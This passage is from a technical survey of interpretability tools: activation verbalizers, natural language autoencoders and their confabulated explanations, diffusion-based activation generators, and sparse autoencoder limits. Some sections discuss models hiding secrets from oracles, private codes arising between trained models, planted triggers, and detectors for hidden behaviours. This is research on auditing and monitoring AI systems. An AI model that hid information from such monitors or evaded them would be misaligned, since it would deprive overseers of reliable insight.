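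Using a copy also makes substitution harder to notice. If the verbalizer adds that Everest is in Nepal, the target has learned that fact too, but may not have been using it at that moment. Li and colleagues' reversed experiment could detect this error only because the two models had learned different facts.

A third problem is that if the target has learned to hide something, an exact copy might hide it too. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by making the oracle from the original model and applying it to the fine-tuned one. This oracle has nearly the same activation format as the target but has not learned to keep the secret. It also has not learned the facts that fine-tuning added, and Li and colleagues' verbalizers scored zero under that condition.

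Models trained to explain themselves can also inherit errors from other models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, an explainer and a simulator produced the training labels, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The paper advises checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) measured how often a network fails to name what its own activation contains. It tested five models on 2,400 sentences that hint at a concept without naming it. For example, a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should make a network represent a black hole before it answers "event horizon". The network first proposes phrases from the single words that its activation favours. The network then reads each phrase, and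 the method compares the resulting activation with the original one.

Depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the clues, the right concept was among the ten highest-scoring entries in 23.1% to 61.9% of cases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. The right concept therefore usually scored well against the network's own activations when it was a candidate, but the networks often failed to propose it. A stronger outside model might help propose candidates, because it could do so without reading the activation, and comparing its suggestions with the target's own activation should give the bad ones low scores.

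## Natural language autoencoders and what reconstruction rewards

A verbalizer trained on questions and answers can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for known answers by rewarding a verbalizer according to how closely a reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its description alone. But a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. In several studies from 2026, most of the checkable claims in such descriptions had no support in the text that the network was reading.

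### From activation to text and back

1. The target network reads a text, and the researchers save the activation h of one token at a middle or late layer. They rescale h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target network, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one of the words. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor is a copy of the target network that stops at the layer h came from. It reads only z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess ĥ.
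4. The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried plain copies of the target network for both models. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word, so they added a supervised training stage. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of each text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation of the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

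Claude reads the text but not the activation, so at this stage both models learn Claude's guesses about what a network would attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, hoping Claude would have fewer preconceptions about it, but did not study the biases carefully.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors than the others. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. For Gemma 3 27B,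 an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. To prevent this, training also includes a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The penalty keeps the text in English by keeping it close to Claude's summaries, and the finished verbalizer still writes in their style.

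Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate some of what an activation contains. Scores improved during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly, as when the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one test. They note that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on every one of these tests, so the results don't show that the explanations contain privileged information.

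### Tests for hidden codes

Two models that train together could develop a private code, in which words mean something to the reconstructor that a human reader would not see. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations and measured how much FVE dropped. Paraphrasing, shuffling passages and translating into French, which keep the meaning, lowered FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but these edits also remove information, so the researchers did not count the losses as evidence of a code.

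However, paraphrases and translations mostly leave names, numbers and quotations unchanged. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment on these details with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Replacing the specific details in an explanation with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe Payment, lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the details lowered it by 0.072. The difference was larger for the models Anthropic had released (0.394 against 0.103). But about 90% of the specific details in the Qwen explanations did not appear in the text.

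The reconstructor therefore relies heavily on details that are mostly false. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the target network was given text saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they correctly indicate that the text gives somebody's real name. A made-up name can also do this in very few tokens, which matters when the length is limited. Shuffling, paraphrasing and translation would not detect such a code, because the names would still be there.

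### How much the text supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. An explanation might correctly link a text to Korean historical records, for example, but name a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) puts these accuracy rates at 64% for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes rather than relying on single claims.

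Lek and colleagues examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judged whether the source text supported each claim in the explanations. To test how informative the explanations were, a judge also answered questions about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the explanation alone.

| Target network | Claims the text does not support | Questions answered correctly |
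|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The judge could also pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Explanations can therefore contain a lot of information even when most of their claims are unsupported. The two smaller target networks have the worst rates, but Llama 3.3 70B does no better than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

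The figures leave out claims about what the network was computing or would write next, because the source text can't confirm or refute them. These are the claims that matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a network suspects it is being tested, and nobody has a comparable error rate for them.

To see how the errors develop, Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during the training of their Claude autoencoders. The two studies used different target networks and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Better reconstruction did not make the explanations more accurate in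 either study.

The explanations did become more specific. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge gave to the correct answer when it saw the right explanation with the probability it gave when it saw the other text's explanation. The log ratio of these probabilities rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the supervised start to between 1.2 and 2.4. Most of the increase came from the other text's explanation misleading the judge more, and a smaller part came from the right explanation helping more. This would be expected if the explanations were becoming more definite faster than they were becoming more useful.

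### Four equally likely directions

An explanation can also add true information without increasing the reward. In an example by Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to be right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Correctly describing the activation as horizontal rules out two of the four possibilities, so it provides one bit of information.

The activations and the reconstructor's guesses are all arrows of length 1. The squared distance between two such arrows is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. Suppose the reconstructor always guesses the arrow pointing right. Without an explanation, its error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true direction, which averages 2. With the explanation, only right and left remain, so its error is 0 or 4, which still averages 2. Every other guess also has an average error of 2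 in both cases, so the explanation can't lower the average error of any reconstructor of this type.

In general, if μ is the average of all activations that fit an explanation, the best achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

For the horizontal pair, the two arrows cancel and μ is zero, as it is for all four. The explanation "right or up" also rules out half of the possibilities, so it also gives one bit of information. Its μ is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, so the best guess points diagonally between the two arrows and has an error of 0.59. Both explanations are true and give the same amount of information, but their errors are 2 and 0.59. The difference comes only from the geometry of the activations that each explanation leaves possible.

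Something similar could happen in a language model that represents praise and blame as opposite directions. An explanation that mentions the writer's strong feelings, but not whether they are praise or blame, would get little reward for that information. It would usually get some, since real activations probably never cancel exactly. A verbalizer could also avoid the problem completely by naming the exact direction, since "right" would reduce the error to 0 in the example. But reinforcement learning improves a verbalizer gradually, and partial progress earns no reward there.

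### Rewarding a whole distribution

This problem arises because the reconstructor must output a single activation. In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues replace the reconstructor with a diffusion model that learns the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. During training, the model receives the explanation and a real activation mixed with random noise, and it predicts the original activation. The verbalizer's reward increases with how much the explanation improves this prediction.

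In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" excludes up, and left is too far away to be likely, so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to about 0.01.

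How much the explanation helps depends on the amount of noise. With almost no noise, the noisy activation already reveals the original, and with pure noise, only the average matters, as it does for the usual reconstructor. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over the range from mostly noise to mostly signal. For the horizontal explanation, the total gain is about one bit, which is the information it contains. This is still a form of the variational bound on information, but with a reconstructor that can represent several separate possibilities at once.

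Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three target networks:

| Target network | Unsupported claims, usual method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered, usual method | Questions answered, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

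Flow-NLA's explanations contain fewer unsupported claims for all three target networks, with no loss of accuracy on the questions, and about half to two thirds as many writing defects. Another test was to predict whether the target network would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA did better on this test for Gemma and worse for the other two.

Most claims are still unsupported, though. Late in training, Flow-NLA's rate of unsupported claims was close to or below its level after the initial supervised training, while the usual method's rate had risen. The new reward therefore seems mainly to stop reinforcement learning from making the explanations less accurate. The four-direction example doesn't explain this benefit, because it concerns true information that goes unrewarded, not false information that earns a reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward,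 too, can favour unsupported wording if it helps to predict the activation.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of reconstructor. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims, first that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the network is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to distinguish the activation from all others. If so, the reconstructor does equally well when the second claim is removed or replaced with a false one, such as that the network is estimating the reader's social class. A change in wording affects the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation or further away, and a false statement can move it closer.

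Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a claim matters for reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from explanations, reconstruction worsened more after the loss of a true claim than a false one, and more after the loss of a false claim related to the text than an unrelated one. They expected this to reduce confabulation during training, but it did not. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order would be expected if only closeness to the text mattered, because true claims about a text are on average the closest to it. All the claims in this test were about the text, not the network's reasoning.

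Denamganaï tested the difference directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. Each test compared the verbalizer's explanation of an activation with a rival explanation. The reconstructor turned both into activations, and the test favored the explanation whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. A human reader would face a harder test, since a person never sees the real activation and did not train alongside the verbalizer.

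The first experiment compared the right explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. In the second experiment, another language model rewrote the right explanation, changing one claim but keeping almost every word the same. One rewrite replaced "trademark" with "copyright". After rewrites that had not really changed the meaning were excluded, 35 conversations remained. The original won only 60.2% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

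The angle between the rebuilt and the real activation shows why the changed claim made so little difference. The reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and a false claim in nearly identical words added only 0.06 degrees to this error. A light paraphrase added 1.78 degrees even though it kept every claim, so rewording the explanation did more damage than making one of its claims false. An explanation from another conversation added 23.86 degrees. The rival explanations did not lose points merely because an outside model wrote them, since a typical paraphrase by the same model lowered the score by only 2.1% of the gap between the original explanation and one from another conversation.

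The second result comes from a small sample, and Denamganaï also assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. But Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from the released autoencoder for the same target network were unsupported. Many of the comparisons were therefore probably between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would pick the original in only about half of those. A fairer test would change only claims that the conversation confirms. The reconstructor's output may also contain more information than the distance measure uses. A small probe trained on that output could tell original explanations from versions with minor wording changes 90% of the time, against 53% for the distance, though Denamganaï has not tried the probe on false claims.

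### Starting from false summaries

The initial supervised training depends on Claude's guesses about the network, so Zhang and Turner changed those guesses to see what would remain after reinforcement learning. They trained all their autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's code, using a fifth of the usual number of documents. A normal autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70.

First, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary, and the verbalizer learned to write it every time. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared from all explanations. A sentence that never changes uses up part of the 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, with comparisons to its merchant networks. After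 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

For the third experiment, Claude had to write summaries that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another model later scored the claims in the finished explanations against the text. Zhang and Turner call the claims it accepted "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody knows what the network was computing.

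| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning did not lead them to the same description of the network. It also made the normal autoencoder less accurate, consistent with Lek and colleagues' findings.

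Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for the high FVE of the false descriptions. One is that a few true words are enough. The autoencoders that Anthropic released for two open models write two paragraphs about the wider context and a last one about the token itself. According to Zhang and Turner, earlier work found that reconstruction collapses without the last paragraph but hardly changes without the other two. Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even in its false summaries. When Zhang and Turner used only the last paragraph of the normal summaries, the autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possibility is that the false claims vary regularly with the text, so the reconstructor can learn to decode them. This would fit the experiment with swapped names.

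These results come from one small target network and a small training set, and even the normal autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. But the Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61), so a higher FVE does not mean more accurate explanations when the target networks differ.

### Limits of form, starting point and reward

Some limits come from the form of the models. A verbalizer reads one activation at one layer, after rescaling has removed the activation's size, and can write a few hundred tokens at most. It may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention networks with a planted trigger that other techniques can detect but the network itself may not be able to name. The usual reconstructor is limited to a single guess, which is the only one of these limits that researchers have already partly removed.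 All of these limits lead to omissions, but they don't explain why a verbalizer would invent a chronicle or a man's real name.

Much of the invention seems to come from the supervised start. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, only 21% of claims were plausible after that stage, before the reconstruction reward was applied. Claude's summaries can quote the text because Claude has read it, but the verbalizer has to reproduce the quotations from one activation. That activation may not contain them, as the altered dates in Li and colleagues' reconstructed texts suggest. Training a verbalizer to write details it can't read from the activation probably teaches it to guess, which is also how Bauer and colleagues explain the errors of verbalizers trained on LatentQA. If this is right, summaries without such details would lead to fewer inventions, but neither study of the starting summaries tested this.

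Reinforcement learning then removes details that don't help the reconstructor, like Carthage, and keeps those that do, whether or not they are true. Changing the reward can reduce the false details. The forum post on rewards added a bonus for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also occur in the source text. Over 800 more training steps, that share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. The false details were therefore not necessary for good reconstruction. This was one experiment on one model, and the bonus counted only exact matches.

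However, a bonus of this kind rewards the verbalizer for repeating the text, which an auditor can already read. Lek and colleagues decided against supervision from the source text because it would steer explanations away from information that only the activation contains. The bonus also has no effect on claims without a name or number to look up, such as that the network is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested.

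## Generative models of activations

Some generators produce activations directly, without the intermediate text that a natural language autoencoder uses. One is the *generative latent prior* (GLP), a diffusion model built by Luo and colleagues. They trained it at several sizes and ran the same tests on each. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that better generators make better tools for interpretability.

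### Learning what normal activations look like

Luo and colleagues ran Llama 1B and Llama 8B on web text and saved one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of each. Training then repeats three steps for each saved activation h:

1. Draw a list of random numbers ε, the noise, as long as h, and a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the two: h_t = (1 − t)·h + t·ε.
3. Give the GLP h_t and t, and have it predict ε − h. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction.

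If one number h of the activation is 2, the noise ε is −1 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture recovers h, since 0.5 − 0.5·(−3) = 2. The GLP generates a new activation by starting from pure noise and subtracting its predictions in many small steps.

Many pairs of h and ε give the same mixture, so the GLP can't determine which pair produced its input. It learns to predict the average over the pairs that fit. Because this average depends on which activations are common in the training data, the GLP learns what normal activations look like.

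The GLP is a stack of MLP layers that processes one token's activation at a time, without access to the text or the activations of neighbouring tokens. Unlike an SAE, it does not rely on the assumption that an activation is a sum of directions. The largest version for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama 1B itself.

### Correcting a steered activation

To steer a network, researchers add a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations while it generates text. Strong steering tends to ruin the text. For example, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards positive sentiment while it continued a sentence about government plans. The output said that the plan was to build a new "1,000,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros.

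The usual explanation is that the steered activation has left the *activation manifold*, the region where the network's activations normally lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving an activation in a straight line from one answer to another gave outputs far from anything the network normally produces, while moving it along a curve fitted to real activations changed the output smoothly and in order from one day to the next.

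The GLP corrects a steered activation as follows:

1. Add the steering vector: h + αv.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Let the GLP remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Put the result back into the network.

The noise hides small irregularities but leaves large shifts visible, so the GLP fills in typical details and keeps most of the intended change. With the correction, the model wrote that the government planned a 1,000-kilometre railway line. The steering was also stronger than without the correction, at 1.6 times the length of a typical activation instead of 1.2, for the same fluency score.

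Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 SAE features and with vectors for three character traits, such as sycophancy. A language model scored the texts, and at equal fluency, those generated with the correction expressed the concept more strongly. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation.

### Sixty times the compute

The loss fell smoothly as Luo and colleagues spent more computing power on training. They fitted the curve

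L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × activations. For the largest GLP on Llama 1B, C is about 6 × 3.3 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10^19. Then C^(−0.169) is about 0.00055, and the loss is about 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76. Multiplying C by 60 divides the second term by 60^0.169 ≈ 2.0, so it halves the gap to the floor of 0.52. If the curve continues beyond the sizes that Luo and colleagues trained, the next steps look like this:

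| Compute | Gap to the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^19 operations | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 60 times as much | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 3,600 times as much | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. Sixty times as much computation would take about 11 months on that processor, or between three and four days on a hundred of them, which many research groups could afford. The next halving would take about 55 years on one processor.

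Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because the mixture alone doesn't determine which noise went into it. So the floor reflects more than what the GLP fails to learn.

A low loss is only interesting if it makes the GLP more useful, and Luo and colleagues tested this in several ways. The *Fréchet distance* compares the averages and the spreads of two collections of activations. For one number per activation it is

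(μ1 − μ2)² + (σ1 − σ2)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. The full version also covers how the numbers vary together. These are the results for 50,000 activations of Llama 1B:

| Compared with real activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real activations | – | 0.22 |
| GLP, 3 layers | 0.5 billion | 0.68 |
| GLP, 6 layers | 0.9 billion | 0.61 |
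| GLP, 12 layers | 1.7 billion | 0.55 |
| GLP, 24 layers | 3.3 billion | 0.53 |
| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion | 1.99 |

The GLP's task was harder because it generated activations from noise, while the SAE reconstructed real ones. On Llama 8B, the GLP's lead over the SAE was much smaller (distances of 5.93 and 6.91), and its samples were still more than twice as far from the real activations as a second real sample was (2.60).

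The second test replaces Llama 8B's activations with reconstructed ones and measures how much worse the network then predicts text. The SAE added 0.198 to the network's loss and the GLP only 0.051.

The GLP's own neurons, which Luo and colleagues call *meta-neurons*, can also serve as features. The researchers gave the GLP an activation with a little noise and read off how active each meta-neuron was. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball, they looked for the one unit that best separates the two answers. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the unit is more active on a random "yes" example than on a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. They also trained probes on all units together. For Llama 8B they found:

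| Features | Best single unit | All units together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Residual stream | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The network's own MLP neurons | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across GLPs of different sizes and stages of training, steering and single-unit probing both improved as the loss fell, and the probing scores had not levelled off. Luo and colleagues conclude that the loss reliably predicts how useful a GLP will be. If this holds, researchers can improve an interpretability tool as they improve a language model, by making it bigger and training it longer. But the evidence so far comes from one family of models, trained in the same way on the same kind of text.

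### Rare states and unnamed concepts

The Fréchet distance barely increases when a generator misses states that a network rarely enters. Suppose that one number in the activation usually varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but is 5 in one activation out of 10,000, when the network is doing something unusual. A generator that never produces the unusual state gets the average wrong by 0.0005 and the standard deviation by 0.0012, which gives a distance of about 0.0000017. A 10% error in the standard deviation of the ordinary activations would give 0.01, about 6,000 times as much. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the GLP misses rare states.

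The added loss is also an average over ordinary text, and the comparison with the SAE isn't quite like for like. Mixing an activation with an equal amount of noise leaves at most half a bit of information per number, but Llama 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so up to 2,048 bits can remain. Naming one of the SAE's 131,072 features takes 17 bits, and the SAE can use only a few features at a time. The GLP may therefore have had much more information to reconstruct the activation from. Luo and colleagues did not match the amount of information available to the two methods.

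In the probing table, the GLP does no better than the residual stream it reads from when probes can use all units, as expected from the data processing inequality. The meta-neurons' advantage comes from the GLP gathering information about a concept into one unit, which is useful to a person who wants to look at units one by one.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) checked this more directly in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*. They trained GLPs on two sizes of ESM-2, a network that reads proteins as strings of amino acids, and tested the meta-neurons on 110 biological annotations. On average, a single meta-neuron beat a single SAE feature, by 0.903 to 0.845 on the smaller network and 0.932 to 0.872 on the larger. But a probe combining 20 SAE features caught up on most of the annotations where the meta-neuron had won, 94 of 104 on the smaller network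 and 101 of 105 on the larger. On properties that vary continuously, such as how strongly a protein repels water, the SAE features were slightly ahead on the larger network. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute most of the GLP's lead to its concentrating information in single meta-neurons, not to its finding new information.

All these tasks concern concepts that people had already named and labelled. A meta-neuron that captured a concept nobody has a word for would not raise the scores, so the scores don't measure whether a better GLP finds more such concepts. Someone also still has to work out what each meta-neuron means. Luo and colleagues did this by looking at the texts that activate it most. Explainers label other neurons the same way, and the method has the same weaknesses here.

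In the protein study, the loss again fell smoothly with compute, but with an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169. At that rate, halving the gap to the loss floor would take about 240,000 times the compute instead of 60. Hinjos and Urcelay warn that the exponent is only a rough description, because their runs cover about one order of magnitude of compute, too little to estimate the floor. Still, a scaling law for one language model's activations may not carry over to other networks.

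### Smoothing, with and without steering

The same step that repairs a steered activation also changes an activation that needs no repair. Hinjos and Urcelay measured this. In their steering procedure, the network replaces a random tenth of a protein's amino acids, and then does so again, for 30 rounds. In half of the runs, the GLP corrected the activations in every round. They ran the procedure with the steering strength set to zero, starting from proteins that attract water and from proteins that repel it. The table shows how much the score for repelling water changed:

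| | Starting from water-attracting proteins | Starting from water-repelling proteins |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.35 | −0.28 |
| GLP correction | +1.15 | +0.54 |

Without the GLP, both groups drifted towards the middle, as expected from random replacement. With it, both became more water-repelling, although the second group already was. The correction by itself moved proteins by 1.77 times the standard deviation of natural proteins. In three separate experiments, it favoured leucine and valine over electrically charged amino acids. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that a move towards the typical has a particular direction, set by what the GLP has learned as typical. A researcher who did not also run the procedure without steering would have mistaken this shift for an effect of the steering vector.

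This is the clearest measurement of smoothing by an activation generator. The effect on a language model may well be smaller, because the network had only 8 million parameters and the procedure added more noise than Luo and colleagues did (t = 0.7) and repeated this 30 times.

The correction also worked as intended. With weak steering, it clearly separated proteins pushed up from proteins pushed down, which the uncorrected procedure hardly did. But when Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through the network again, the activations were no more typical with the correction than without it, so the repair had not lasted.

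The example with the rare state suggests that a better generator would not necessarily smooth less. Mixing the value 5 with an equal amount of noise gives about 2.5. Ordinary activations are so much more common that they produce this mixture about 14 times as often as the rare state does. A perfect model of the activations would therefore assign a higher probability to an ordinary original, and its best single estimate would be about 2.7. The GLP takes 20 small steps instead of one, but each step relies on an estimate of this kind. If the rare state had the value 10 instead, ordinary activations would almost never produce the same mixture, and a perfect model would restore it. More training lets a GLP learn the rare state but doesn't make that state more common.

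This is still an inference for language models, because Luo and colleagues did not test it. The risk matters mostly for experiments that correct an activation and then draw conclusions about the original network. It matters little if the goal is only to get fluent text from a steered model.

Terms like "on-manifold" can hide this problem. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) defines the activation manifold as the set of activations that its learned decoder can produce, but the target network's activations are not guaranteed to lie in that set.

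### Web text, single tokens and one layer

The GLP is also limited by its training data, as Luo and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They trained it on web text and then applied it to the chat version of Llama 8B. Its added loss rose from 0.051 to 0.086, while the SAE's rose from 0.198 to 0.222. They call this minor, and the GLP's loss was still much lower than the SAE's. But the GLP's loss grew by about two thirds and the SAE's by about an eighth, so the GLP lost proportionally more accuracy on unfamiliar activations.

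The GLP models one token at a time, so it doesn't measure whether an activation fits its context. It would treat an activation that represents Paris the same way in a travel guide, where it is normal, and in a lentil recipe, where it is very odd. This is an inference from the GLP's design. Luo and colleagues list modelling several tokens together as future work. They did train one GLP on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, though its Fréchet distance at the middle layer was somewhat larger (0.66 instead of 0.55).

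*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator similar to the GLP that also receives the layer, the token's position and a description in words, such as "Be concise and harmless". The generator can classify an activation by reconstructing it under several descriptions and choosing the one that gives the smallest error, an idea related to the diffusion reconstructor in Flow-NLA. But the descriptions come from about 270,000 labelled examples, so the method again depends on concepts that people have named. It also has to choose one of the descriptions it is given, even if none of them fits.

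A generator's failures may also be useful. Luo and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using high loss to flag unusual activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) builds a detector on a similar idea by training a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text only. The reference model never learns to imitate the hidden behaviour, so the mismatch between the two models should be small on ordinary prompts and large where the hidden behaviour is active. An auditor should measure this mismatch before smoothing, which would remove it.

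### A sparse autoencoder as a restricted generator

An SAE is also a generator of activations, but one with a much narrower range. Its output is

ĥ = b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each z its activity. Only a few of the z's may differ from zero, often 64 of many thousands, so the SAE can't produce an activation that needs more features than that or directions that it has not learned. This is an omission, but one that researchers can at least measure, because the difference between h and ĥ is known for every activation.

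The usual measure, variance explained, can be badly misleading, however. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of many language models, one direction accounts for almost all the variance because of a few enormous values at certain tokens. Their SAEs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, and that part contains almost everything that distinguishes one ordinary activation from another. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of it, but this error is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so it barely affects the score.

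SAEs are affected much less in the two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested, where the dominant direction accounts for 70% and 78% of the variance. Figures from different studies are also hard to compare because their definitions differ. *Dark matter* is the common name for what SAEs leave unexplained, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers use it for several quantities with different denominators.

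### Features that depend on the random seed

The features an SAE learns depend on the random directions it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that two runs shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

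Part of the reason is that the same activation often has several equally good descriptions. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an activation has strength 10 along it. One SAE might reconstruct it from a single feature (1, 0) with activity 10. Another might use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activity 6.25, because the second coordinates cancel. A third could use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activity 8.33. All three reconstructions are exact, and they have the same training loss in a common type of SAE that only limits the number of active features.

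Delisle and Tan show how this can mislead researchers looking for the most important features. The standard test of importance is ablation. Removing (0.8, 0.6) in the example leaves (5, −3.75), which is too weak and points in a wrong direction, so such features look extremely important. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in the worst-affected models had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

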